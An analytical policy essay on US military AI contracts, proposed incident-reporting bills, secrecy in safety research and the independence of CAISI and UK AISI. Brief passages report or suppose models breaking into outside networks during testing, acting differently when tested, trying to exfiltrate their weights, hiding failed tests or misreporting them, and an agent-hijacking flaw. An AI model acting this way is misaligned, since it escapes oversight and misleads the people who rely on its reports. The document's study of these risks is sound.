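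Khlaaf and Myers West point out that the United States developed these methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union. AI companies now cite a supposed race with China as a reason to move faster and accept more risk. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this leaves technologists deciding how many deaths are acceptable, a choice Starr would have left to democratic institutions.

Engineers in many industries state such thresholds precisely, using "safety integrity levels" for protective equipment such as a valve that shuts off gas in an emergency. At the lowest level, the equipment may fail between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed. At the highest, it may fail no more than once in 10,000. Khlaaf and Myers West find no comparable numbers in the labs' safety frameworks. In these, labs claim, for example, that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but do not define catastrophe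 or give an acceptable probability.

Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about the term "safety case". Traditionally, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Labs now apply the term to general models with no particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this to aviation, where regulators certify a specific aircraft design and could not certify vehicles in general. Officials who know the older meaning may assume that a lab's safety case is just as rigorous.

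The paper gives the example of an Israeli military algorithm that used data from nearby cell towers to predict how many civilians a strike might affect. It didn't account for phones that were switched off or for children without phones. A general test of an AI model's abilities would be unlikely to reveal this flaw, but an engineer looking for hazards in that particular system might well ask about it.

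Khlaaf and Myers West's strongest point, about the missing numbers, also applies to NSPM-11, in which the president required reliability without saying how often a system may fail. Their claim that AI safety language has displaced older standards is less convincing. In NSPM-11 the president avoided the word "safety" and ordered standard methods for "Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation", the tradition they want to preserve. If the Pentagon uses AI that it hasn't tested properly, its hurry to adopt the technology seems a more likely cause than the labs' vocabulary.

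The best reply to the paper is that this kind of threshold works only when engineers can measure how often a system fails. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, under conditions like those of real use. They can do this for a valve, but battlefield conditions change constantly, and some AI models behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. Much of alignment research aims to solve the second problem.

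Khlaaf and Myers West also treat the danger of AI systems acting on their own as speculative. That was easier to argue in 2025. By the time The Intercept published the Pentagon contracts in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. Anthropic's assessment partly supported both sides. A misconfiguration had connected the test systems to the internet, the sort of hazard traditional safety engineers look for. But Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real.

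A defender of the paper could answer that the military shouldn't use a system for targeting if nobody can measure how often it fails. That seems right for targeting, but it would be too strict for a model that summarises maintenance logs, where a mechanic can catch most mistakes. By the paper's estimate, agreeing on thresholds could take years or decades, so the Pentagon would do better to start with the few uses in which an error kills people.

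### Companies that forecast their own risks

The Pentagon's July 2025 contracts gave four companies a formal role in judging the risks of their own technology. The companies agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict the dangers of future models. According to The Intercept, the reason given in the contracts is that the labs have a clear view of what is coming next and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

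Khlaaf told the news site that letting companies report on the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest. She said the labs' forecasts had so far offered little evidence and emphasized risks that suited the companies, such as an arms race. She also thought the recent break-ins raised doubts about whether the labs were fit to help build guardrails. She would prefer the Pentagon to rely on independent assessments.

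The conflict of interest can distort a forecast in either direction. A company may play down a fault that would cost it a sale, or exaggerate a foreign threat that makes the sale seem urgent. But the labs' staff know more about their unreleased models than anyone else, so the Pentagon should ask them. The clause is reasonable if the Pentagon treats these forecasts as one source among several and checks them against tests by bodies such as CAISI. Officials could also ask for predictions with dates and probabilities, so they could later see which companies had been right.

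### The draft language on refusals

Two of the documents the government released to The Intercept indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize how often its model refused military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI both said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contained no such provision.

The released documents don't contradict the denial, though both parties had reason to play the matter down. A draft strongly suggests that somebody wanted the language at one stage, but it is weak evidence of what the parties finally agreed. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract, so outsiders can't tell what it says about the model's behaviour.

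Defence bodies can have good reasons to want fewer refusals. A public chatbot may refuse to discuss explosives with a bomb-disposal officer, or the effects of nerve gas with an army doctor. For them, each refusal is a failure of reliability. But training the model to refuse less could also make it more willing to help with unlawful surveillance. A contract that sets only a target for the overall refusal rate would reward a company for removing justified refusals as well as unhelpful ones. It would be better to measure separately how often the model refuses lawful requests and how often it complies with unlawful ones. The company and the defence body would still have to agree on which requests were unlawful, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses suggests that this would be difficult.

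### Public money for alignment and assurance

Section 5(d) of NSPM-11 makes research on the same four properties a priority "in fulfillment of mission requirements, including constitutional protections". The White House did not specify how much funding this research would get. It also asked for plans for an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. The phrase about mission requirements suggests that agencies will mostly fund research that makes particular military systems dependable. That could still help safety researchers elsewhere, since a good method for detecting when a model is about to fail should also work outside the military.

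DARPA has funded several programmes of this kind. AI Quantified looks for mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can and can't do. SABER aims to build a team that attacks battlefield AI systems to find their weaknesses. The programme closest to alignment is In the Moment, which began in 2022 and concerns decisions such as which casualties to treat first after an attack. Researchers identify the traits that guide a trusted human expert's choices, then measure how closely an algorithm's choices match that person's. Because this aligns the algorithm with one chosen expert, the result is limited by how well that expert was chosen.

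DARPA requested about $242 million for AI research in 2026. Only part of that was for assurance, the work of showing that a system behaves as it should, so the figure is a rough upper limit on the amount requested for assurance work.

Britain has put public money directly into alignment research. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from the government and partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and offered grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026, new partners including OpenAI had helped raise the fund to £27 million (about $36 million), and 60 projects had been selected. The whole fund, including the companies' contributions, is less than a fifth of the maximum value of each of the four Pentagon contracts.

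A second British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to give AI systems the kind of numerical safety guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. If it succeeded, it would answer much of Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about missing numbers, although somebody would still have to decide which numbers were acceptable.

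### The October 2026 Senate bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would make the Pentagon monitor the companies that sell it frontier AI. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the bill as a way to use the military's purchasing power to enforce safety standards before Congress passes broader AI laws.

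The bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, and would give the defence secretary 180 days to write the rules. The companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights and training, and what security measures protect them. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

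Despite its name, the bill covers alignment as well as security. Vincent explains that companies would have to report past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took autonomous actions that nobody had asked for. An earlier Gillibrand bill, from June, links the two topics even more clearly. The incidents that companies must report under it include attempts by foreign adversaries to steal information about a model, and cases in which a model "autonomously attempts to exfiltrate" its own weights, meaning that it tries to copy itself out of the company's systems (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). A security officer would see both as attempted theft, while an alignment researcher would be much more interested in why the model tried to copy itself.

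The June bill went further on harmful use. According to Senator Gillibrand's office, it would require a senior official's written approval before the military deployed "high-consequence" AI, including systems that support lethal targeting. It would also set a policy that AI may support analysis but can't replace accountable human judgment in decisions to use force. The October bill focuses on what companies must report, which may make it easier to pass, since Banks presents it mainly as protection against spies.

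By early December, the October bill had shown no public sign of advancing beyond its introduction. Its ideas could still become law through the annual defence authorization act. Banks discussed with Fox bipartisan provisions for that act that would require government AI contractors to report possible insider threats. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a Pentagon programme to report, track and fix AI incidents. A weaker proposal, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have the Pentagon issue security guidance that contractors would not have to follow.

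## How secrecy changes safety research

The October Senate bill would require AI companies to report worrying behaviour by their models to the Pentagon within seven days. Another lab's model may well have the same fault, but that lab wouldn't receive the report. Much safety research has spread through open papers, but state involvement brings more of it under rules that restrict who may read it.

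### Four kinds of secrecy

| Kind | Who imposes it | What it covers | Can anyone appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Officials with legal authority to classify | Information that the government owns, produces or controls | Cleared staff can challenge it internally; outsiders can request a review or sue, but judges usually defer to the agency |
| Prepublication review | The agency that employed the writer or gave them access to secrets | Books, papers, talks and posts on related subjects, often for life | Yes, within the agency and then in court |
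| Export control on knowledge | The Commerce Department, or the State Department for military technology | Unpublished technical knowledge on controlled subjects, if it would reach a foreigner | Mostly within the department, since Congress has limited court review |
| Company confidentiality | The employer, through contracts and trade-secret law | Weights, training methods and any results the company wants to keep private | Usually only to managers, though the law protects confidential reports of suspected crimes to officials |

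American officials classify information under a 2009 executive order that forbids doing so merely to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. They generally can't classify a private lab's own discovery unless the lab made it under a government contract or the government otherwise controls it. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because by law a bomb design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Congress has not passed a similar law for AI.

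Prepublication review can apply to a researcher for decades. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it to the agency. The government didn't argue in court that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court still let the government take his earnings from it. Someone who tests models at an intelligence agency for two years may have to submit papers on model testing for review long after leaving.

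Export controls generally exempt published information. If a safety method involves controlled technology, a lab may therefore find it legally simpler to publish the method than to explain it privately to a foreign colleague.

A company may withhold a result because a rival could copy it or because customers might not like it, even if publishing it would not threaten national security.

### Findings that help attackers

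Some safety findings are also instructions for an attack. If a tester discovers a prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, anyone who reads the prompt can use it until the developer fixes the fault. Security researchers usually tell the developer privately and publish later, often after about 90 days. This works when the developer can fix the fault in time, but it works badly for openly released models, because nobody can recall the copies, and for widely used encryption, which takes years to replace.

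Many other findings are of little use to attackers. If a coding model reports that software passed tests the model never ran, its users need to know, but a criminal would gain almost nothing from the information. The case for secrecy therefore depends on whether someone could do harm with the description alone, and on how long the problem will take to fix. Knowing that a finding concerns a military system or came from a secret agency does little to settle either question.

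### Errors that nobody catches

The usual case against secrecy is that errors go uncaught, teams repeat each other's work, and outsiders have to take claims on trust. How serious uncaught errors are as a problem depends on how easily a small group can check its own result. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with its Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use.

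Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) why the HAWK attack is much easier to check than the AES result. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtle speed-up. A computer can check a formal proof of it, but human experts often still have to check that the researchers proved the right theorem.

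Many claims in AI safety are closer to the AES result. A lab that reports "our model hides its mistakes in fewer than 1 percent of tasks" may have counted correctly but used tasks in which hiding a mistake was pointless. Outsiders are good at noticing this kind of error because they don't share the original team's assumptions. Secrecy also leads teams to repeat each other's work, but this is less harmful, since two teams that independently reach the same answer have at least checked each other if they eventually compare results.

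### How a finding reaches other labs

Suppose a researcher discovers that her lab's model is more likely to hide failed software tests when the user mentions a deadline. If she publishes, the finding might spread like this:

1. She releases her prompts and scoring code, and reports that the model hid failures in 12 of 100 runs.
2. A university group repeats the experiment on an open model and finds a bug in her code. The correct figure for her model is 7.
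3. A testing body adds the corrected test to the set it runs on every new model.
4. Two rival labs run the test and find the same fault. One of them fixes it by adding examples of honest failure reports to its training data, and describes the fix.
5. Other researchers try to break the fix by rewording the deadline, and the labs improve it.

If an agency classifies the finding, the process stops at the second step. The university group has no clearance to see it, so the bug stays in the code and officials keep believing the figure of 12. The testing body may be able to run the test in a secure room, but it can't give the prompts to the labs. It might tell a lab that its model failed without explaining how.

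The fourth step is the hardest to carry out in secret. A lab can arrange clearances for a few of its staff, but the engineers who train the model may be foreign citizens or may not have applied for clearance. A cleared employee would have to ask them to change the training data without saying why. If the fix reveals the fault, the lab can't describe the fix to anyone else.

Agencies can repair some of this by releasing an unclassified summary. A sentence such as "Models may hide failed tests when users mention deadlines" would be enough for another lab to start looking for the behavior, even without the prompts. But somebody has to write the summary and get permission to release it, and officials may face more blame for releasing too much than too little.

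### The June order to CAISI

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. In May the Commerce Department had removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

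Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. He argued that published evaluations help other researchers, and he wanted CAISI to keep working alongside the NSA instead of giving way to it. He also noted that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and reported serious security flaws in DeepSeek's open models, so that businesses could avoid them. Budd accepted that some work must stay secret and asked for publication only "to the extent possible".

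The DeepSeek reports seem the best argument against a blanket ban on publishing evaluations. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open models and test them, so withholding evaluations of them protects few American secrets. Withholding them might hide how CAISI tests models, but CAISI could publish the results without the sensitive methods. Evaluations of unreleased American models are different because they contain company secrets and may describe attacks that still work.

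The letter doesn't appear to have changed the policy. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), in November CAISI was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Its staff were also reporting to the White House, which raises a separate question about political control.

The order also doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds of secrecy. An agency can decline to publish a report without classifying it, and no official then has to show that publication would cause harm. Outsiders can request the report under freedom of information law, but a response can take years, and the law exempts companies' trade secrets.

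### The NSA's part in model testing

The NSA's role grew as CAISI's public role shrank. Under the June executive order, the NSA develops the classified cyber test with the Treasury and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. As Budd points out, the NSA's director also decides when to share the results with AI developers and researchers. A lab could therefore submit a model for testing and not learn everything the testers found.

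In August an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme. In December VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models.

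VandeHei did not list these models, so it is hard to tell how many there were beyond the Anthropic and OpenAI models that the government held up in June. The NSA disputed part of the story, telling Axios on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). That denial is too broad to settle whether the agency delayed a particular model.

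The NSA is worth involving because its staff know secret methods of attack. They can tell whether a model has invented a new method or rediscovered one that spies have used for years, which civilian testers often can't. But their expertise is mainly in cyber operations, and it would help much less in finding out whether a model deceives its developers. Putting alignment tests through the same classified process would restrict who could use them without adding much relevant expertise.

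The NSA's two jobs, intercepting communications and defending American networks, can also conflict. A flaw in foreign software helps with interception but endangers any American networks that use the same software. A company that reports a flaw to the NSA can't be certain which job the agency will put first.

### The secret framework of August 2026

The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

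Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) described the subject of the talks as "secret safety measures". It isn't clear that the two sides agreed on any that day. The White House announced no agreements after the meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). There was still no sign of the framework's release by early December.

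Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such important technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). A writer at The Next Web argued that companies couldn't publicly evaluate or challenge the gate the government had created with classified tests, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview. A columnist at Semafor agreed that nobody approves drugs or tests car safety by secret methods, but suspected that the government was hiding very little because it hadn't yet worked out how to do the job.

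The critics are right to object to secret rules, but it is less clear that they are right about secret tests. Test questions lose their value if developers can train a model on the answers, and a list of hacking tasks that a model can complete might help a criminal choose a target. Publishing the deadline for finishing a review, or the procedure for disputing the result, would not help attackers, so the administration could publish those and keep the questions classified.

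The Trump administration has since shown that it can publish commitments when it wants to. On 29 September, President Trump released the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made voluntary commitments to safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

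On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption used on the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws don't affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They told the government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

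*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing week before the announcement. On Monday Anthropic published a different result, a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards that independent cryptographers judged impractical. On Wednesday the NSA urged a faster move to those same standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies. It also joined two other government bodies in denying that there was any "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Bitcoin plunged, and one official said that people didn't have to hoard food.

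Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, blames the lack of detail for much of the speculation. Neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or said whether the findings break them or only weaken some of their underlying assumptions. Some people feared that banks would be open to attack within days or weeks. The companies' statement probably reduced the panic, and a fuller one on Wednesday might have prevented some of it.

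Withholding the methods still seems right. This is close to the strongest case for secrecy, because a description of the method might be enough to start an attack and replacing the world's encryption will take years. Withholding the names of the affected algorithms is harder to judge. Publishing them would help administrators decide which systems to replace first, but it would also help attackers decide where to look. The NSA's advice to move everything to the new standards makes the names less necessary. The NSA also gave this advice publicly, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to keep the weaknesses for its own use.

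Outside cryptographers can't check the findings the way they could check the attacks that Anthropic published in July. They have to rely on the word of the two companies and the US government, which referred to the discoveries in its own announcement.

People also disagree about whether the research should continue. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it, but couldn't establish whether all of them did. The NSA didn't say whether it had made such a request, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had already argued against a pause, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an interest in this conclusion, but two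 labs found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too. A pause would also stop the labs from learning what their own models can do before releasing them.

### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

The best quantitative evidence on how secrecy affects research comes from American patents. From 1940 the government could order inventors to keep a patent application secret if disclosure might harm national defence. The order stopped the patent office from granting the patent and barred the inventor from describing the invention or filing abroad. By the end of the war the office had issued more than 11,000 orders, many for radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It then cancelled nearly all of them.

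The economist Daniel Gross used these orders as a natural experiment in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), comparing inventions that had been under secrecy orders with similar ones that had not. A patent that cites an earlier one usually builds on it or does something similar, so citations roughly measure follow-on invention. Gross found that secrecy reduced follow-on invention and restricted commercial use. The orders also seem to have succeeded in keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

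Officials chose which inventions to keep secret based on their military value, so the secret ones were unusual from the start, and some may have had few peacetime uses. Comparing inventions within the same field reduces the resulting bias in the study but can't remove it.

The general finding probably applies to AI safety, since researchers can't build on work they can't read, but the size of the effect will differ. A wartime secrecy order lasted at most about five years, in fields where a new design might stay useful for a decade. AI companies replace their models within months, so even a one-year delay could make a safety finding obsolete before anyone else reads it. The harm from wartime secrecy was also mostly commercial, as when an inventor couldn't sell a better radio valve, whereas a lab that never hears of a safety fault may release a model that has it.

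### The NSA and academic cryptographers, 1977 to 1981

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious work on codes, and did it in secret. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT followed in 1977 with RSA, a practical system based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

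In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that its cryptography conferences might break arms export law. He wrote as a private citizen, and the agency denied having told him to. Stanford's lawyers advised Hellman, a tenured professor, to present his students' papers at a conference that October, because the university could more easily defend him than the students. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two patent applications, including one from George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew both within months after public protests. Justice Department lawyers also concluded that year that requiring a licence to publish academic cryptography would probably violate the First Amendment.

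The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried negotiation. A study group of academics and officials recommended a voluntary system in 1981, under which researchers could send papers to the agency before publication and ignore its advice if they disagreed. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers submitted papers, but open cryptography kept growing and now protects online banking and most private messages. Strong public encryption has made interception harder for spies and police, as Inman had feared, but the gains to everyone else look much larger.

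A less public episode from the same years is closer to a secret safety finding. While designing the cipher that became the American standard, IBM's researchers discovered a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened their cipher against it and, at the NSA's request, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990. Until then, IBM's customers were protected, but other designers built ciphers without knowing about the attack, including a Japanese one called FEAL that turned out to be very weak against it. A classified alignment finding could similarly leave rival labs' models with a flaw that the lab that found it had fixed in its own.

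The dispute over publication applies less well to AI. In 1977 a student could make a discovery in cryptography with pencil and paper, so the government would have had to restrain a whole profession. In 2026 a handful of companies own the most powerful models, and officials can make a request to all of them in an afternoon. These companies also want government contracts and permission to release their products, so they have more reason to comply than tenured professors did. The government might therefore be able to impose secrecy on the labs for a while, even though it failed to do so with universities.

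### Britain's secret discovery

James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, thought of public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman did, and showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found what was essentially RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the equivalent of Diffie and Hellman's method in 1974. GCHQ classified all of this work and didn't reveal it until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

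GCHQ kept its work secret for 27 years, but open researchers matched Williamson's result in about two years and Cocks's in about four, without knowing of either. GCHQ made little use of the idea, partly because the computers of the time were slow. The academics quickly saw that the idea could also produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and companies then turned it into products. Diffie later recalled Ellis telling him that the academics had done a lot more with the idea than GCHQ had.

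For AI safety, the case suggests that secrecy may give a lead of only a few years before someone else has the same idea, and perhaps much less now that several labs run similar models on similar problems. A few years can still be useful if defenders use them to replace a weak system. But if GCHQ's successors kept a safety method to themselves, it would protect only their own models during that time, and the danger might come from someone else's model.

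The case of Ellis, Cocks and Williamson can also mislead readers about how long secrecy lasts. People know about their work because outsiders repeated it and GCHQ eventually released the documents. If an agency made a discovery in 1970 that nobody has repeated, it may still be secret, so outsiders can't count it as evidence that secrecy sometimes lasts.

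## How independent safety institutes inside government are

In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models, and it did. A government institute can be free from companies and still be under tight political control, though people often call such institutes independent because they have no product to sell. An institute's independence is easier to judge if we divide it into five powers: choosing what to study, getting access to models, publishing, keeping staff and leaders through political change, and having its findings acted on.

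Suppose a government tester suspects that a new model does careless work when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking. She is free to choose what to study if she can spend three months on this question even though her minister would prefer tests of the model's hacking ability. She has good access if the developer lets her see the model's reasoning as well as its answers. She is free to publish if her report comes out even when it embarrasses the developer or a minister who has praised it. Her job is secure if she will keep it after an election. Her finding has an effect if the developer fixes the model, or if someone with authority delays the release until the developer does.

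The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, has most of these powers. It can demand records and wreckage, and it publishes its reports, but it can't make an airline or a regulator follow its recommendations. Its members serve fixed terms, though President Trump removed one partway through a term in May 2025. The NSA, by contrast, sees unreleased AI models and can reportedly slow their release, but it publishes almost nothing about them.

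### Who runs CAISI

The Commerce Department created CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office. Later that month, news reports said that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of the roughly 3,400 people at NIST, the institute's parent agency. The cuts targeted employees on probation, which usually covers the first year of a federal job. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) explains that this could have ended the institute, because most of its staff were recent hires still on probation. A new safety body is therefore most vulnerable to this kind of cut just after it has recruited its experts.

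The institute survived, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and gave it a new emphasis on innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", although the institute had never had regulatory power.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, then dropped him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published by the conservative news site The Daily Signal, gives the official version, which is that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

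According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the Washington Post reported that Burns had to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also blames his ties to Anthropic, and says he held the job for four days.

The accounts differ on whether Burns ever held the post. The official version gives no reason why he lost it, so it doesn't contradict the Post's explanation, which seems likely to be right. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and none of these accounts mentions an objection to Burns's work at OpenAI. If Commerce had been worried about an ordinary conflict of interest, it could have asked him to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about his former employers.

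Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*. The department's April statement, as Mitchell quotes it, called Fall "the next Director" and didn't mention a time limit.

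CAISI's acting director is now Arvind Raman, an engineer who has also headed NIST since 30 June. In July the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by 8 November, when ABC News published an Associated Press report on the centre.

Raman also shares control with the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in about April to help manage CAISI. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had made the change necessary.

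Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. Its $10 million a year would pay for 59 researchers at the lowest salary in the top federal grade, with nothing left for computers. But more money wouldn't make up for staff being afraid to report bad news. The two former officials who described the new arrangement to the Associated Press asked for anonymity because they feared repercussions for people still working there.

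### What CAISI can study, see and publish

CAISI's researchers have some freedom to design their own tests. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes their comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models. They used nine public benchmarks and PortBench, an internal test of whether a model can rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language.

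Politicians have more say over which broad subjects the institutes study. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to examine whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points. That is a legitimate question, but a safety researcher choosing freely would probably not have made it a high priority.

CAISI has gained access to more companies' models while its other powers have weakened. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in 2024, under President Biden. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, a month after Burns's removal. According to Meyer, Elon Musk's companies had not even signed up to help the original institute develop its guidelines. Companies might be more willing to share models with a body that keeps its results private, but the new agreements came before the halt to publication was publicly known.

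All this access is still formally voluntary. But since the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market in June, a company might hesitate to refuse the department's testers. This kind of pressure can help CAISI get access, but it depends on what the department's leaders want at the time, so a legal right of access would be more reliable.

CAISI can still publish some work on methods. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much more people can do with a model than without it. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. Guidance on methods is useful to other testers, but the public can't learn from it whether a particular model is dangerous.

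### Who acts on CAISI's findings

Companies have acted quickly on some of CAISI's findings. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer on its own. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the agent's computer session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

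That was an easy case, because OpenAI had every reason to want the flaws fixed. The test would be harder if CAISI found a flaw that would take months to fix and the company had already announced a launch date. CAISI can't order a delay, so it would have to persuade the company or another part of the government.

The government doesn't always seem to rely on CAISI's advice. Commerce forced Fable 5 off the market even though, by Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers thought well of its safeguards. It isn't clear whether Commerce overrode its own experts or acted without waiting for their opinion. If their opinion came later, it may have helped to get the model restored.

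Well-connected officials can also raise concerns about a model without going through CAISI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's worries about the effect of Anthropic's Mythos on the financial sector reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Wiles doesn't usually deal with day-to-day AI policy, but she was receptive and helped reopen contact with the company. Bessent may well have been right to worry, but a small institute with an acting director is at a disadvantage if access to the chief of staff counts for more than test results.

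### UK AISI's remit, money and legal position

UK AISI went through a change of government with less disruption. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created it in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025, Labour replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. Meyer notes that the government explicitly ended its focus on societal issues such as bias and AI-fuelled disinformation. The institute continued its research on catastrophic risks, including the possible loss of human control over AI. Its researchers have considerable freedom within their remit, but ministers can change the remit at any time.

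UK AISI also has a much larger budget than CAISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. UK AISI has quoted a figure of £66 million (about $88 million), and in 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. This funding helps protect its independence, because an institute that can pay for its own experiments has less need to ask AI companies for computing power. In the United States, however, Anthropic has promised to supply computing power for government testing.

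UK AISI was not set up by an act of Parliament, so a minister could close it without Parliament passing a law. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. A year later the government had not introduced a bill.

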